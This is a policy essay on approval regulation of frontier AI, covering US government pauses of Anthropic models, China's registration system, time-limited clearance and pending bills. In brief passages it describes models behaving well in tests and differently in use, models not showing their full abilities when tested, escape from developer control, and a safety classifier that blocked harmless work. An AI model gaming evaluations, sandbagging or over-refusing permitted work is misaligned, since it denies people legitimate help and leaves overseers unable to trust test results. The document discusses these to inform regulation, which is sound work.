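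The concessions are better evidence of political leverage than the shutdown itself. By the end of the talks, Anthropic had promised staff, computing power and early access, much as drug companies offered lower prices while hoping for quick reviews. McChesney's theory of rent extraction predicts this kind of bargain. However, Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and its concessions mostly help them do their job. A promise to change a model's political opinions or drop the limits on military use would have been far more suspicious, but there is no sign of either in the published terms.

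### An emergency response

Officials also had good reason to be alarmed. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to it in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so one company's caution was no longer enough to contain the danger. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that no regulator could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos to everyone, and that governments need the power to pause such a release.

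This explains the events of the spring and early summer fairly well. Officials who hear on a Friday that someone has broken the safeguards on a public model cannot yet know whether the flaw is trivial, and a pause of two or three weeks gives them time to find out. Export controls were a clumsy tool because they depend on a user's nationality, which has little to do with whether the user is a criminal. A power to suspend one model for a fixed period would have been more direct, and might have let Anthropic keep Fable available to customers it had already vetted.

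The emergency explanation becomes less convincing with time, because even a real emergency in June does not require a secret procedure in November. By September an official was describing review as the policy for every new frontier model, and the government had finished its framework but kept it secret. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have for decades combined public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware with classified methods of assessment.

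### China's registration system

China has an explicit approval system. Under interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The process has four main steps:

1. The company tests its training data and the model's answers against a technical standard.
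2. It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which examines the file and tests the model itself.
3. The provincial office sends the application to the national office for a second review.
4. The regulator adds the service to a public list, with the company's name, the province and the date.

An app built on a model that is already registered goes through a simpler local procedure.

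The standard, first published in February 2024, covers 31 risks, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breach of privacy. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The second limit stops a model from passing by refusing everything. A public limit of this kind would have made it easier to judge Fable's new classifier, which blocked harmless work more often.

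The interim measures set no deadline for the review, and companies commonly wait several months. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August. The measures had taken effect only 16 days earlier, so the regulator could move quickly for a prominent company. A separate filing that describes the service's algorithm has a deadline of 30 working days once the paperwork is complete.

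The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total passed 500 during 2025. The approval requirement has evidently not limited the market to a handful of companies. But the list omits failed and abandoned applications, so it cannot show how strict the regulator is or whether small companies wait longer.

Chinese companies have some influence over these rules. The April 2023 draft would have required them to guarantee that their training data were accurate, while the final version called for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted research and internal use. Companies and academics had criticised the draft, and large technology companies take part in the committee that writes the technical standards. The changes favoured the industry, but this does not prove that the companies caused them, because the government also wanted Chinese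 AI to catch up with American models.

Political control is much easier to demonstrate in China than in the United States, because the measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and the tests check whether they do. The review was designed mainly to control content, so a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects could pass it and still be very good at breaking into computers, the ability that led American officials to intervene.

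## Whether time-limited clearance would suit frontier AI

China publishes the rules of its AI review but sets no deadline for it. The United States limits its review to 30 days but keeps most of the rules secret. A time-limited clearance would combine public rules with a deadline. In its simplest form it has four parts:

- One civilian office takes the application and makes the decision. Other agencies, including the intelligence services, can advise it but have no veto.
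- A published threshold determines which models need clearance.
- The office has a fixed period, such as 30 days, to review a complete application.
- The law sets the default rule in advance.

Unlike the American arrangement of 2026, this would be true approval regulation, because the office could refuse.

### The case for a public timetable

A developer that knows when a decision will come can arrange computing power and customers for that date. Small developers would probably gain the most. A start-up cannot tell whether the secret framework covers its model, but it could check the model against a published threshold. Applying the same time limit to every company would also reduce the advantage that companies already known to an approval office tend to have.

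Time-limited clearance would also make it harder for officials to extract favours, because they could not threaten indefinite delay and would have to give written reasons for any refusal, which a court could examine.

A regulator's power to refuse clearance also changes how companies test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that required testing and a veto strengthen each other. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard is usually higher than its own. A company that needs clearance for next year's product also has reason to behave well over this year's. Both incentives are much weaker under voluntary review.

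### The case against an approval office

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that AI is ready for approval on the FDA's model. Drug approval depends on conditions that took decades to develop. The regulator knows what the product is (a molecule) and who makes it, can see that trials are taking place, and has tests for the likeliest harms. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for generations, for instance, and can estimate its probability from large samples. Nobody can yet estimate the probability that a model will escape its developer's control. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch between AI and drugs, together with the difficulty of enforcing the rules, the greatest obstacle.

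They also cite a warning about clearing products on the promise of later tests. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

Carpenter and Ezell think governments may overcome these obstacles by learning from lighter rules. In 1906 American officials could only inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones. They began reviewing medicines before sale in the 1930s. AI regulation could likewise start with registration and incident reports. The weakness of this plan, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that governments might learn their first serious lesson from a catastrophe.

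*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a central regulator, partly because it would adapt too slowly. In Ball's scheme, the government authorises and oversees several private bodies, which certify developers that choose to join. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The private bodies compete, so they can try different methods.

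Competition may well produce better tests, but a developer with poor safeguards would look for the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes measures against such a race to the bottom. A voluntary scheme also gives a developer that doesn't fear lawsuits little incentive to join, and damages paid after a disaster don't undo the harm.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro makes a broader case against approval. He compares models to software and speech, which Americans may generally publish without permission, and notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The aircraft comparison has little force against a 30-day review, though it would be more relevant if the review period kept growing.

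Castro also fears political interference, and asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if officials could have delayed its models. A month after he wrote, officials took two of Anthropic's models off the market, although no law required models to be approved. Officials can therefore interfere without an approval regime, but a permanent approval office would give them an opportunity to do so at every release.

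Castro's best argument concerns foreign models with open weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An American office cannot stop a developer abroad from publishing them. An American review still gives defenders some time to repair their software if foreign models are several months behind, but it mainly handicaps American companies if foreign models have caught up. Castro would instead give more money to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, and keep its work with developers voluntary.

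### How AI differs from drugs

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but Ball points out that developers change their models almost weekly. A company that waited 30 days for each weekly update would always have about four in the queue. This calls for a different trigger: the office could review a model only when its abilities had grown by a set amount since the last version it examined. If the office measured from the previous update instead, a developer could avoid review by splitting a large gain into many small updates. Ball would regulate the company as a whole, which suits routine security and record-keeping but could miss a sudden jump in one model's abilities.

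A trigger based on the amount of computation used in training is easier to apply, but it goes out of date. Ball notes that several early thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would regulate the largest developers, counts later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But it would let officials only raise that threshold, not lower it. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400 per cent more efficient each year, so a year later a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would fall below the threshold.

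The danger can also begin before release. A failed drug is harmless on the shelf, but an unreleased model can be stolen by thieves or used by the company's own staff. Here too the trigger is wrong, because a review before public release comes too late. A longer review could even increase the danger by extending the time in which only the developer has the model. Officials could require permission before training starts, but they would then have to judge a model that does not yet exist. Inspecting the company's security and its internal use of models is more practical. A developer might hide a training run from officials, but Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies supplying the computing power could detect it.

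Open weights are the best reason for a longer review, since nobody can recall them. The earlier worked example assumed that a dangerous product would stay on sale for a year, and a shorter review was worthwhile if that product's weekly harm was less than 4.6 times a safe product's weekly benefit. Published weights might circulate for ten years, which would lower the limit to 0.46 times the weekly benefit, and few dangerous models would do so little harm.

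The tests are poor, which is a reason to doubt approval itself. Testers look for dangers they have already imagined. Banks' stress tests before 2008, for example, did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also cite research suggesting that training might teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. Suppose that ten models in a hundred are dangerous and the tests catch six of them. About 4 per cent of the models that pass are then dangerous. If three of those six behave well only in tests and so pass too, the figure rises to 7 per cent, not far below the 10 per cent before testing.

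Running the same tests for longer would not help, although extra time could allow different ones, such as a study of the model's internal workings. Tests also give an office better grounds for refusing a model than for clearing it. Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do so, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, because it may not have used its full abilities. An office should therefore avoid calling a cleared model "safe", because the public may then trust it more than the evidence warrants.

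The small number of developers makes an approval office easier to run and easier to capture. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when there are few firms to watch. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and argues that the government could test their models itself instead of building a market of private assessors. But the government would have to hire people who had worked at those laboratories and might want to return. That is a reason to pay staff better and limit conflicts of interest, but it has little bearing on how long a review should last.

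### What delay has cost in Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on delayed models. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation.

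These regulatory delays mostly involved data protection law, especially uncertainty about training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though the relevant parts had been in force for only ten months and officials could not yet enforce them. The delays are therefore poor evidence about approval deadlines. They are better evidence about the effects of unclear rules, since they became rarer over time, possibly because regulators had explained how the law applied. There were none among models on general release in the first five months of 2026.

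The delays also seldom affected the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top model, but developers there could use it from the first day. Europeans could also use rival chatbots, so most probably lost little.

GovAI counted delays without estimating how much they harmed users. Each day of an American review could do more harm, because the review would hold back a model everywhere instead of in one region. If the review covered every leading developer, users would still have the previous generation of models, but companies trying to repair their software would have to wait for a better tool. Early access for defenders, which the executive order of June 2026 already allows, would reduce that harm.

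### The bills before Congress

None of the main bills would create a full time-limited clearance. The FRONTIER Act came out of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a separate bill by Senator Mark Warner. OpenAI published its own proposal in June, and Khan examined it clause by clause.

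| Proposal | Who decides on release | Time allowed | If the time runs out | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | The developer | No waiting period | No deadline to miss | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | No waiting period; orders last 45 or 90 days | The order expires, though the secretary can renew a 90-day order on a fresh finding | As above, plus a redacted audit |
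| Secure A.I. Development Act | The developer | The NSA gets the model at least 21 days before release | The developer can release it | A register of models |
| OpenAI's proposal | The developer, after a compulsory CAISI evaluation | A period set by Congress | The developer can release it without penalty | The findings and the developer's response |

Under the June draft, a developer could publish its report on a model on the day of release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act keeps that rule and adds an emergency power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the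 order, and could then go to court.

Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only by using the emergency power. This limit would have made the Fable 5 episode more orderly, but officials might still use export controls by citing a different danger, such as espionage.

The FRONTIER Act also borrows from the idea of private governance by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier with access to their records at any time. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. This would give verifiers a good reason to be strict, even though developers hire them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification and had Ball as a fellow, welcomed the bill. But it wanted the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps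 before a catastrophe was imminent.

Warner's bill comes closest to a fixed review. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The agency could offer guidance but not block the release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The bill would cover models based on their ability to do dangerous tasks. That criterion should stay useful longer than a fixed computation threshold, but officials would first have to agree on tests for it.

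Some proposals would go further. According to Khan, Anthropic has asked for a testing regime in which the government can block or reverse a release. Anthropic might gain from a rule that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, but the rule would also give officials power over Anthropic's own models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the government a similar power to block releases. Talks on the draft between negotiators from both parties had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

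Congress had passed none of these measures by early December 2026. The House Science Committee had approved its share of the bills split off from the June draft, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was before a different committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

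Democrats will then control both chambers. They will have at least 56 senators, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. President Trump could veto whatever they agree on. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

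### A 30-day review, worked through

A practical design would require clearance only for models whose dangerous abilities have grown by a published amount and for models near the frontier whose developers plan to release the weights. Inspectors would cover everything else through regular checks on developers. CAISI has the most testing experience of any civilian office, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. An independent office with CAISI's staff would avoid that conflict.

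The developer files its application against a public checklist, and the office has three days to say what is missing. The 30 days then begin, and a request for further data cannot restart them. Suppose that by day 30 the testers have finished their work on hacking but only half of their work on biological weapons. The result depends on the default rule:

| Default rule | What happens after day 30 | Main weakness |
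|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer releases the model with half the biology tests undone | Developers gain by sending slow or confusing material |
| Refusal | The developer applies again and waits up to 30 more days | The office can stop a model by doing nothing |
| Open-ended wait | The model stays unreleased until the testers finish | Officials can bargain over the date |
| One 14-day extension | The testers have until day 44 to finish | The law needs a second default for day 44 |

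A rough calculation supports the extension. Suppose the office reviews 20 models a year and fails to finish four of them on time. Suppose also that one model in ten is dangerous and that the remaining tests would catch 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. Approval by default would release 0.24 dangerous models a year that the tests would have caught, or about one every four years. The extension would allow the office to catch them, but would delay 3.6 safe models a year by 14 days each, about 50 days in total. Refusal followed by a new 30-day review would catch no more dangerous models and would delay the safe ones by a total of 108 days.

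Khan also prefers a time-limited extension over automatic release. The second default should depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer could release it on day 44 to customers whose identity it has checked, and the office could suspend it if the last tests went badly. If the developer wants to publish the weights, it should have to wait for an explicit decision. A court could order the office to decide, so that officials could not refuse by staying silent.

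The office would also need protection from each of the routes by which companies, and sometimes politicians, have influenced other regulators:

| Route of influence | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Companies supply the first draft of the threshold | Officials log contacts and publish outside drafts from the day work begins |
| Companies shape the tests | The office has the final say on methods, and outside experts check them |
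| Testers hope for a job with an applicant | A second team repeats a random sample of reviews, and senior officials face a cooling-off period |
| The applicant runs most of the tests | The office repeats some at random and requires a short summary of the worst results |
| The applicant sends too much to read | The office limits the length of the file |
| Favoured companies skip the queue | The office reviews models in order of filing and publishes the dates |
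| Politicians trade clearance for concessions | The office publishes its reasons and any promises the developer made, and courts can review them quickly |

The sampling and the second team would be the most valuable, because they would work even if nobody admitted to any influence. They are also among the most expensive. Khan infers from the Obernolte–Trahan draft that CAISI would get about $100 million a year, and expects it to struggle to match the industry's salaries. Fees could fill the gap, but an office that depended on fees from five companies would have to negotiate with them unless Congress fixed the amounts in law. The budget matters most if a missed deadline means approval, because an industry that wanted no review could then get much the same result without repealing the law, by persuading Congress to leave the office short of testers.
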